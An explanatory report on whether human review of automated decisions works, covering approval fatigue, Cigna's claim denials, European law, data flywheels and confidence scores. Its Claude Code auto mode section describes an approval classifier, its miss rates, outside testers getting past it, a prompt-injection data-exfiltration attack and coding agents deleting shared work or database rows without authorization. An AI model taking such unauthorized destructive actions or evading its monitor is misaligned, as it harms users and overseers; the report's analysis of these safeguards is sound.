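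### AI agents and the skills of the people who supervise them

People who use AI agents often approve actions in this way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to them. The user of an agent has to get a task done and also judge whether each step towards it is safe. The agent produces plans, commands and reports faster than anyone can read them, and repeated requests for permission lead to approval fatigue, in which people approve with less and less scrutiny. Developers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will do what its plan says, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

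Mitchell and colleagues add that these users stop doing the work that taught them to recognize a mistake, so "oversight degrades the overseer". If developers then train the agent on users' approvals, it may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that it will fail. The evidence on lost skills is also early, and much of it concerns people who use AI to do their own work. A moderator who spends the day on difficult posts is still practising judgement. The danger to skills seems to come mainly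 from handing over the underlying work, so it is greater for a programmer who no longer writes code than for a specialist reviewer.

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, similarly told The Register in June 2026 that people who have to approve agents' actions again and again do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but misses a real emergency after weeks of false alarms, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. Brandwine prefers "accountability end to end", under which whoever deploys an agent answers for what it does, even if they didn't approve each step.

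Brandwine gave no measurements, and Amazon has a commercial interest in the question. It sells an AI recruiter that interviews candidates with no human in the loop, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. But Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes how Amazon responded to a series of incidents by adding reviews by senior engineers for code changes made with AI. The two positions may be compatible, since a senior engineer who reads one risky change does a different job from a user who approves a stream of commands.

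### Green on oversight as a licence for bad systems

Some sceptics think a weak safeguard is worse than none. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasize human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects anyone, because most research available at the time found that people were poor at telling when an algorithm was wrong.

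Police in London who used live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges did depart from pretrial risk scores, but frequently to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. By contrast, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

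These failures can happen even when errors are common. Detroit's police chief admitted that the department's facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time, yet officers arrested a man because of a clearly incorrect match. Selective review is meant to give reviewers a queue full of errors, but this helps only if they can recognize those errors.

Green's second criticism is that oversight policies make flawed systems acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case before it because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. If the scores don't change sentences, using them is pointless, and if they do, the court's worries about accuracy and due process remain.

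Reviewers also take the blame. After the Detroit arrest, the companies behind the technology blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although the department's leaders had chosen the system. Bhasker (2026) argues in *The Accelerated Swivel Chair* that when a tired reviewer at a company lets mistakes through, they gain "the false legitimacy of human judgement" and are harder to trace than a machine's systematic errors. Policymakers often answer doubts about an algorithm by adding a person to the process. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call this habit the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

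Green wants an agency to justify each system in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before adopting it. He does not want governments to remove human reviewers and let the algorithms decide alone. He says whether oversight can be improved is an open empirical question, so his argument is compatible with any review process that testing shows to work.

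### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per denied claim

The best-documented accusation that review had become a formality concerns Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") checks each test or treatment against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. Cigna says the system approves matching claims automatically. Claims that don't match go to company doctors, called medical directors, who sign the denials.

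ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in March 2023 that Cigna doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February, roughly 3,000 every working day. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials at once, without opening a patient's file. If so, the 1.2 seconds is an average over batches, and the doctors may not have looked at most claims individually.

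The costs explain why anyone would build such a system. An ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. Requiring a doctor to review each denial had protected patients even when no one caught a mistake, because it made small denials too expensive. PxDx removed that expense. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim, which is less than ordinary reviews would have cost.

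Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although documenting one would probably have required a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

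Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that PxDx reviews take place after treatment, so they can deny payment but not care. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in the lawsuit that followed. It says its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. The patient's medical record is not on that list. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

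Policyholders sued Cigna in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd found that three of the six plaintiffs had never had a claim go through PxDx (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). He dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits but let the other three argue that Cigna had breached its duties to them. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", but Drozd wrote that this reading conflicted with the plain language of the plan (quoted in Hilton, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, 2025).

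At that stage the judge was deciding whether the plaintiffs had a case to argue, and no trial has yet settled how long the doctors spent. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, shows that the two sides were still questioning witnesses and that a trial was set for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

If ProPublica's account is right, Cigna's review was a formality because of how the company designed it, not because the doctors' attention faded over a long shift, the reason Bainbridge gave. The process let doctors sign in bulk, and Cigna sent them monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had handled. No one outside the company knows how many of the denials were wrong. ProPublica later reported that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which cover mainly older people, appealed about one in five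 refusals to authorize treatment in advance, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. That success rate cannot be applied to PxDx, because those were different decisions and people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

### What a person affected by a decision may be owed

Lawyers and philosophers who defend a right to human review start from the person who receives the decision. An error rate describes a whole population and does not show whether a refusal was right for one person, who may have circumstances that the designers never considered. Van Terheyden's reply that only a test could have documented his deficiency describes such a circumstance. A reviewer with access to the file and the authority to change the result can recognize the force of that reply. Green agrees that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context,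 though he thinks a general right to a human decision may be unwise.

The other part is answerability, which means that somebody should have to explain the decision, face questions about it and suffer some consequence for having been careless. Brandwine notes that people fear losing their jobs or going to jail and agents do not. On this view, the person affected may be entitled to human review even if the reviewer makes slightly more mistakes than the machine, much as a defendant is entitled to a hearing even when the evidence of guilt is overwhelming. The cost calculation behind Chow's rule does not account for this entitlement.

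A language model can read an appeal letter and respond to the reasons in it, which weakens the claim that only a person can listen. It is harder to make a machine answerable for a decision, but answerability doesn't obviously require a person to look at every case, since the head of an agency could answer for a system that runs by itself. The rights argument is therefore strongest when someone wants to contest an unfavourable decision. It gives much less support to routine sign-off, and hardly any to reviewing claims the machine has approved.

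### What European and British law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. For contracts and consent, the organization must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A fully automated refusal of credit can therefore be lawful if a person will reconsider it on request.

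Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, organizations have an incentive to add a person who just signs off. European data protection authorities responded that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and Britain's Information Commissioner's Office said that a decision still falls under Article 22 if a human has merely "rubberstamped" it. Green draws three conditions for meaningful involvement from these and similar documents: the reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the system reaches its results, and consider all the relevant information instead of depending on the system's answer. He objects that none of the documents gives a standard for deciding whether a particular review process meets these conditions.

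The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score, and the agency argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, people would lose their protection whenever one company calculated the score and another acted on it. Article 22 can therefore apply even when a person signs off on the final decision.

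Britain has since loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, allows most significant decisions to be fully automated if the organization informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. The act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers may specify in regulations what counts as meaningful. Britain now relies mainly on review after a complaint, which Green regards as weak protection because it leaves it to people who have already been harmed to object, and they may not know that they can.

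Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it), override results and stop the system. For most systems, a person does not have to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks list what overseers should do but contain little about whether they realistically can.

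Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Testing the two arguments

The rights argument fails by its own standard if the reviewer does not really decide. A doctor who never sees the file cannot consider a patient's reasons, and one who signs 3,000 denials a day cannot seriously answer for each one. Such a review may leave people worse off than an openly automated decision, because the organization can claim that the decision was not "solely" automated and deny them the protections that would otherwise apply. Defenders of a right to a human decision therefore need evidence that reviewers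 change decisions when they hear good reasons.

It is hard to tell from the records organizations usually keep whether human review has become a formality. If a system is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 99% of the time, and a person who clicks "approve" without looking agrees 100% of the time. Some official guidance nevertheless treats very frequent agreement as a sign that nobody is really reviewing. Time per case can show that reviewers aren't reading, as an average of 1.2 seconds would, but an average of three minutes does not prove that anyone read carefully.

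Real review also takes a lot of time. Three minutes for each of Cigna's 300,000 denials would take 15,000 hours, the work of about 50 doctors for two months. If Cigna gave a half-hour hearing only to the 5% of patients it expected to appeal, it would need 7,500 hours, and the other 285,000 denials would stand without anyone considering them.

The sceptics' argument depends on how far reviewers' attention falls and whether better working conditions or interfaces can restore it. In the queue of 5,000 cases that contains 1,800 errors, reviewers would still correct 1,260 errors a day if their catch rate fell from 80% to 70%. At 10%, they would correct 180 and add 64 by wrongly overriding correct decisions, which is little improvement for 250 hours of work. The remedy also depends on why attention falls. Cigna could have stopped its doctors from signing denials in batches of 50 without any new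 theory of attention, but it would have had to give up much of the saving for which it built the system.

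## The case for reviewing decisions until a machine can take them over

Some people see review as a stage that each kind of case passes through, whereas the sceptics' argument concerns people who check a machine's decisions indefinitely. A reviewer who settles a case also produces a training example, so after enough reviews the system should be able to decide similar cases alone. In the example of 100,000 decisions a day, 5,000 daily reviews would yield 1.25 million labels in a year of 250 working days, all from cases that were difficult for the system. Supporters call this a data flywheel. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the Chinese delivery company SF Express, where auditors already review every case and so supply correct answers "at zero marginal cost". On this view, reviewers whose attention will eventually fade may still be good enough if the machine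 takes over before that happens.

The queue need not shrink to nothing, because new kinds of difficult case keep arriving. Suppose each retraining lets the system take over a share *a* of the daily queue *Q*, and *n* new difficult cases a day appear before the next retraining. Then

$$Q_{t+1}=(1-a)\,Q_t+n,\qquad\text{which levels off at}\quad Q=\frac{n}{a}.$$

If the system takes over 30% of the queue each time and 500 new cases a day appear, the queue falls from 5,000 to 4,000, then to 3,300, and levels off at about 1,670. In the injury survey, Covid reports and the new classification both added such cases, which sent work back to human coders.

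### From a reviewed case to an automatic decision

Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 deferred cases each day are refund claims for late parcels. Reviewers decide these claims and record their answers, and engineers retrain the model on both the new answers and older ones. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, a study of customer support at Airbnb, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained on both old and new data was more precise than one trained only on new data, by 8% on older cases and 4% on recent ones.

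The engineers then test the model on cases they kept out of the training data. This catches changes that look like improvements but aren't. At SF Express, a practitioner replaced 62 decision rules with a much simpler set of four, and accuracy fell to about 67%, below that of a language model with no rules.

The next step is a silent comparison, often called shadow mode. The new model decides live claims, but nobody acts on its answers, and reviewers don't see them, so they can't just agree with them. A third person settles the disagreements. The comparison needs a lot of cases if mistakes are serious. A model that gets 1% of claims wrong has a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right, so a perfect run of 300 is only modest evidence that its error rate is below 1%. Equally strong evidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes a perfect run of about 3,000.

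If the results are good, the company lowers the threshold for refund claims and keeps it the same for everything else. The earlier threshold of 93.5% was based on a reviewer error rate of 4%. If the comparison shows that reviewers err 8% of the time on refund claims, Chow's rule lowers the threshold for those claims to 89.5%. Coverage can also grow without a change in threshold, because retraining may raise the model's confidence on claims where it used to be low.

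Say the model now decides 900 of the 1,000 claims and gets 2% of them wrong. That makes 18 errors a day where reviewers would have made 72, and it frees 45 hours of work at three minutes a case. But nobody now labels those 900 claims, so the company would not notice if fraudsters learned what the model approves. An audit sample of 20 a day, or 100 a week, would contain about two errors in a normal week and about ten if the error rate rose to 10%. The company would then raise the threshold again and return the claims to people, if it still employs people who know how to judge them.

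### Uncertainty sampling

Training on deferred cases resembles uncertainty sampling, a method Lewis and Gale (1994) describe in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. The model scores all the unlabelled examples, a person labels the few with the least certain predictions, and the model retrains before the process repeats. A deferral queue also selects uncertain cases, so the company gets training examples from reviews it would have paid for anyway.

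A simple example shows why this can take fewer labels than choosing cases at random. Suppose posts have a severity score from 0 to 1,000, and a model must find the cutoff above which a platform removes them. Each time a person labels a post in the middle of the range still in doubt, that range halves, so ten labels locate the cutoff to within one point. Ten random labels leave about a sixth of the scale in doubt on average, and getting within a point takes roughly 2,000, because most fall far from the cutoff, where the model could already infer the answer.

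Random sampling also does badly when the category of interest is rare. If one text in a thousand belongs to it, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. Lewis and Gale tested their method on Associated Press headlines, using ten subjects that each covered between 0.07% and 0.5% of the headlines. For each subject, they started with three examples and let the model choose four more headlines to label in each of 249 rounds, for 999 labels in all. In the best case, random sampling needed 500 times as many labels to do equally well.

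Later results are more modest. *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design*, a 2026 paper on designing the rubber seals that guide car windows, reports that 15,000 chosen labels matched 30,000 random ones on a measure that penalizes large errors heavily. But a model trained on about 76,000 chosen labels had a higher average error (0.063) than one trained on 60,000 random labels (0.050). Tests in *probly* (2026) on data in tables found that most of the uncertainty measures tested did not beat random choice. Labeling the cases where the model's top two answers were closest, one of the simplest strategies, worked best.

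*Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) found contradictory results across earlier comparisons and noted that practitioners rarely use active learning. According to *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), chosen cases may be no more useful to label than random ones when the model starts with very little data, when people label large batches between retrainings, or when the incoming cases change. The last two conditions are common in a review queue. If 5,000 cases go to reviewers before the model retrains, hundreds of them may be nearly identical.

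The theory behind the largest savings also assumes that every label is right and that some rule separates the classes perfectly. A job title such as "firefighter/paramedic" breaks the second assumption. The model's uncertainty about it will stay high however many examples people label, so uncertainty sampling will keep selecting it.

### The Postal Service's remote encoding centres

The longest record of a handover comes from the US Postal Service. In 1994 it opened a remote encoding centre in Salt Lake City for letters whose addresses its machines could not read. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Assessment of the Remote Encoding Center Network Consolidation Process* (2008) explains that a sorting plant sent an image of the envelope to a centre, where an operator called a keyer typed in the address. The centre sent the result back to the plant, and a machine printed a barcode on the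 letter. The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016) reports that keyers often needed little more than a second per image.

By 1997 there were 55 centres. Route Fifty's *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (1999) reports that machines could read 2% of handwritten addresses that year and about 53% two years later. An article in Mailing Systems Technology by a vice-president of Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, dates the 2% figure to 1995 and says the rate eventually reached 89%. The Postal Service closed 30 centres between September 1999 and the end of 2001, and USPS's *2001 Comprehensive Statement on Postal Operations* attributes the closures to better recognition. Eight centres were left at the end of 2007, and since 2013 there has been one, in Salt Lake City.

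The first two rows below come mainly from Srihari and Setlur's *Pattern Recognition at the US Postal Service*, the third from The Salt Lake Tribune, and the last from USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024).

| Period | Centres | Read by machine | Images keyed by people in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–97 | 55 | 35% of letters without a barcode | 24 billion |
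| 2004–05 | 15 | 90% of letters without a barcode | 6 billion |
| 2015 | 1 | 99% of letters, 80% of packages | 2 billion |
| 2024 | 1 | about 99% of addresses | about 840 million |

The Salt Lake Tribune gives a lower figure of 19 billion for 1997. Between 1999 and 2007, the number of keyers fell from 30,200 to about 5,700, and the network's operating costs fell by 41%.

This is good evidence that human review can shrink enormously without being abandoned, but much weaker evidence that the software improved by training on reviewers' answers. In its account, Lockheed Martin credits new handwriting software from the State University of New York at Buffalo and Parascript, developed under a contract that gave the contractor a share of the savings. None of these histories attributes the improvement to training on the keyers' answers. People also sent fewer handwritten letters, which reduced the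 work regardless of the software.

The Postal Service did not rely on the keyers' answers to test the software either. In *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems*, Lawson, Setlur and Govindaraju planned a test set of a million handwritten images from at least 120 sites. People would label 100,000 of these, chosen at random, with the correct code. The labelling tool let two people label the same image separately and a third settle any difference. A company that wants to hand refund claims over to a machine would need something similar on a smaller scale.

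The closures were easier than they would be in many organizations. The Postal Service had planned the centres as temporary, about 70% of the staff were temporary employees, and the Inspector General found little resistance. Even so, the Salt Lake City centre, which opened with an expected life of ten years, still had more than 730 employees after thirty. As machines became able to read letters, the Postal Service gave the keyers large envelopes, parcels and change-of-address forms, which kept adding to *n* in the queue equation.

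### Airbnb, JD.com and SF Express

Deployments built around language models are more recent, and the published results contain much more information about the models than about how much work people still do.

At Airbnb, Zhao and colleagues had 40 support agents label more than 5,000 cases while serving customers. The system proposed two replies. The agent chose the better one, recorded whether they used it and why, rated the help documents it drew on, and added any that were missing. Engineers could then retrain the models in weeks, compared with three months under the previous process. Recall, the share of relevant documents that appeared among the top 75 search results, rose 11.7%, from 0.634 to 0.708. Precision, the share of the top eight results that were relevant, rose 14.8%, from 0.357 to 0.410.

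Those gains are relative to a model with no such training. A model trained on labels from Airbnb's older process, in which people annotated cases afterwards, reached a recall of 0.670 and a precision of 0.394. The move to live labelling therefore accounts for about half of the gain in recall and less than a third of the gain in precision. Agents adopted the system's replies 4.5% more often, but a person still handled every conversation. The pilot showed better suggestions and faster retraining, but not a fall in human review.

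Lu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SHERLOCK*, came closer. Their system investigates suspected fraud at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, and gives a human expert its verdict and reasons. In a randomized test, 80% of requests went to the new system and 20% to the old one, which gave templated explanations. Experts took an average of 3.13 minutes per case with the new system and 15.24 with the old. Human effort per case therefore fell, but Lu and colleagues do not report whether people saw a smaller share of cases. Total effort did not fall, by their figures, because daily capacity rose from 945 cases to 4,600. At the average time per case for each system, that is about 240 hours of work a day both before and after.

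JD.com also watched the system for 90 days. Whenever the rate at which experts accepted its analyses fell by 5%, the system began a new round of training on their corrections. This happened twice as fraudsters changed tactics, and acceptance recovered each time, to 86% and then 87%. Retraining can evidently reverse a fall in acceptance, but acceptance doesn't measure accuracy, because an expert who checks less will accept more. In the randomized test, experts accepted 82% of the new system's analyses and only 31% of the old one's. Yet in a separate test on 1,000 labelled cases, the old system wrongly flagged 4% of harmless cases and the new one 10%, while the two systems caught nearly the same share of fraud (82% and 84%). Experts may have accepted more of the new system's analyses largely because the explanations were better.

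The SF Express system decides whether to approve appeals over who is liable for damaged parcels. Zha and colleagues recorded two expert auditors at work, had a language model turn the recordings into rules, and repeatedly corrected the rules by grouping the errors and fixing their causes. One cause was that the company's software showed a parcel's current liability code instead of the original, which auditors knew from habit but nobody had written down. As a result, the rules gave wrong results on cases that a reviewer had just changed.

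During a 22-day deployment, programmers turned the rules into ordinary code. Zha and colleagues evaluated the system on 3,349 cases. On the 993 used to develop the rules, it matched the auditors 79.6% of the time, while approving every appeal would have matched them 74.6% of the time. On 1,462 held-out cases, the figures were 77.3% and 76.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. Overall accuracy understates the system's value, because it finds some of the appeals to reject and approving everything would find none. Auditors still reviewed every case and saw the system's answer before giving their own. Zha and colleagues warn that seeing the answers first may have biased the auditors' labels towards agreement and inflated the accuracy. They expect high-confidence cases to bypass review eventually, but none had done so.

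A study of an assistant for employees at the chip company NVIDIA is even further from a test of the theory, because it measured quality and speed and there was no review queue to shrink. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) used 495 negative ratings to find the assistant's common errors. They then replaced the model that sends each question to the right part of the system with one a tenth of the size, which was 96% accurate and responded 70% faster.

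The injury survey and the Postal Service remain better evidence on the central claim than any of these, since both recorded how much work moved from people to software. The newer projects may well shift work in the same way, but weeks or months are not long enough to tell.

### Facebook's M and Amazon's Just Walk Out

Some companies have not completed the handover even after years. Facebook launched M, an assistant inside its Messenger app, for a small group of users in California in 2015. Software handled the requests it could, and employees did the rest, such as telephoning a company on a user's behalf. Their work was supposed to train the software to replace them. Facebook closed M in January 2018, and Wired reported an insider's estimate that M had never automated more than 30% of requests. The Postal Service's keyers only had to find addresses, but users could ask M for anything, so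 new kinds of request probably arrived faster than the software could learn the old ones.

Amazon's Just Walk Out shops use cameras and shelf sensors to work out what each customer has taken, and charge for it without a checkout. The Information, a technology news site, reported that people had to review about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, when Amazon's target was 50. Amazon called this inaccurate and said the workers mainly labelled video to improve the system, checking only the small minority of visits where the software could not reliably determine what a customer had bought. In April 2024 Amazon announced that it was removing the technology from its Fresh supermarkets in the US, but it continued to sell the system to other shops.

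Amazon's reply gave no percentage, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. Part of it may be over what "review" means. When a worker watches a recording and notes that a customer put the yoghurt back, the note can be used to correct a bill, train the model, or both. Anyone who claims that review is shrinking has to say which use they mean, because a company could automate every bill and still employ as many people to watch video.

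### Claude Code's auto mode

In the handovers described so far, the machine took over more of the decisions. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has begun to hand over the approval as well. By default, it used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file, and users approved 97% of these requests. In auto mode, a second model approves or blocks the action. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026.

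Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the agent's actions are checked. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can undo. Most other actions go to a classifier with two stages. The first stage quickly allows or blocks the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, the second stage reasons about the same information at more length and may allow it. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision.

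Anthropic tested the two-stage classifier on 10,000 real actions by its own employees. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, or 850 interruptions per 10,000, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%, or 40 per 10,000. But adding the second stage also raised the share of harmful actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. This was measured on 52 real cases in which the agent did something harmful that the user had not authorized, such as deleting shared work after a vague request to tidy up. With so few cases, the full classifier's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

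When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again. People therefore see a few sessions that have repeatedly gone wrong instead of a stream of mostly harmless commands. That should help with the sceptics' complaint about rare errors, though the user isn't told about dangerous actions that the classifier allows.

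Anthropic describes auto mode's classifier as a general-purpose model that follows written instructions about what to block, rather than one trained on users' approvals. By that account, auto mode is not a product of the retraining cycle. This may be an advantage, because Mitchell and colleagues warn about training on the approvals of tired users.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the strongest evidence from real use. It covers sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allowed such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

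Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product and did not assign users to the two modes at random. People who choose auto mode may give the agent different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions three times as often, perhaps because those sessions run longer, auto mode would have had a slightly higher rate of serious harm per session. The result is consistent with an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers mostly approved a dangerous command, but it isn't enough by itself to establish that the classifier caused the difference.

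Outside firms tested resistance to deliberate attacks. Apollo Research found ways past the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened it, the classifier missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

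The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the testers' experiment, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He describes an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to download some files before running its tests, with a tool that secretly sends the user's data to an attacker. Each command looks routine, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could catch the attack. He would rather run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm, so that safety depends less on a human or machine approving the right commands.

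## Whether machines know which decisions they are likely to get wrong, and whether people do better on them

Sending uncertain cases to people reduces errors only if the machine's mistakes are concentrated in its low-confidence cases and the reviewers do better than the machine on those cases. A system could identify its own mistakes almost perfectly and still gain nothing from review if the reviewers found those cases just as hard.

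Deferring cases to a reviewer reduces errors only if the reviewer is more accurate than the software on those cases. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time overall and the reviewer 90%. If the software would be right on 70% of the cases it defers and the reviewer on 80%, deferral prevents 100 errors per thousand reviews, even though the reviewer is less accurate overall. If the reviewer is right on only 65% of them, deferral adds 50 errors per thousand.

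### Risk-coverage curves

To check whether mistakes cluster at low confidence, an organization can sort past cases with known answers from the machine's most confident decision to its least, then work out the error rate among the top 90%, the top 70% and so on. Plotting the error rate against the share of cases included, or coverage, gives a risk-coverage curve. The table uses invented numbers for a system that makes 100,000 decisions and gets 3,000 wrong.

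| Coverage | Decisions left to the machine | Errors among them with a good confidence score | Errors among them with a bad confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 3,000 (3.0%) | 3,000 (3.0%) |
| 90% | 90,000 | 720 (0.8%) | 2,610 (2.9%) |
| 70% | 70,000 | 140 (0.2%) | 1,960 (2.8%) |

With the good score, the first 10,000 cases reviewed include 2,280 errors and the next 20,000 include only 580. With the bad score, all 30,000 cases together include 1,040 errors, barely more than the 900 expected in a random selection.

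The curve depends only on how the score ranks the cases, so a badly calibrated score can still be useful. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example of bad calibration in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved geometry problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and state a probability for each. They then removed unsuitable problems, leaving 87. The model's average forecast was 62%, and it settled nine problems, or 10%.

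Still, the forecasts helped distinguish the problems the model would settle from those it wouldn't. It settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%). A randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, though this figure is rough because there were only nine successes. A mathematician with time for 17 problems would do well to start with the ones the model rated highest, even though it settled far fewer of them than the 13 or so its forecasts implied.

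An operator can correct for bad calibration by choosing the threshold from measured error rates, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics did with its 1,000 recoded injury reports, but no threshold can correct a bad ranking of which decisions are most likely to be wrong.

### Getting a confidence score from a language model

The bureau's injury coder computes a probability for every code it could assign. A language model writes text, so the operator has to obtain a score another way. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the methods that need no extra training into three groups: token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, and confidence that the model states in words.

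A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. If the answer is a single word such as "remove", the probability of that word can serve as the confidence score. Longer answers are harder to score, because several wordings can express the same decision and split the probability between them. Some companies also don't let customers see the probabilities. In one variation, the operator asks the model whether its own answer is correct and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested both methods on a small DeepSeek model with multiple-choice science questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 38 percentage points for the answer's own token probabilities and 32 to 34 for the true-or-false check, so neither score could safely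 be read as the chance that an answer was correct.

The easiest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask the model to rate it, but small models do this very badly. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better.

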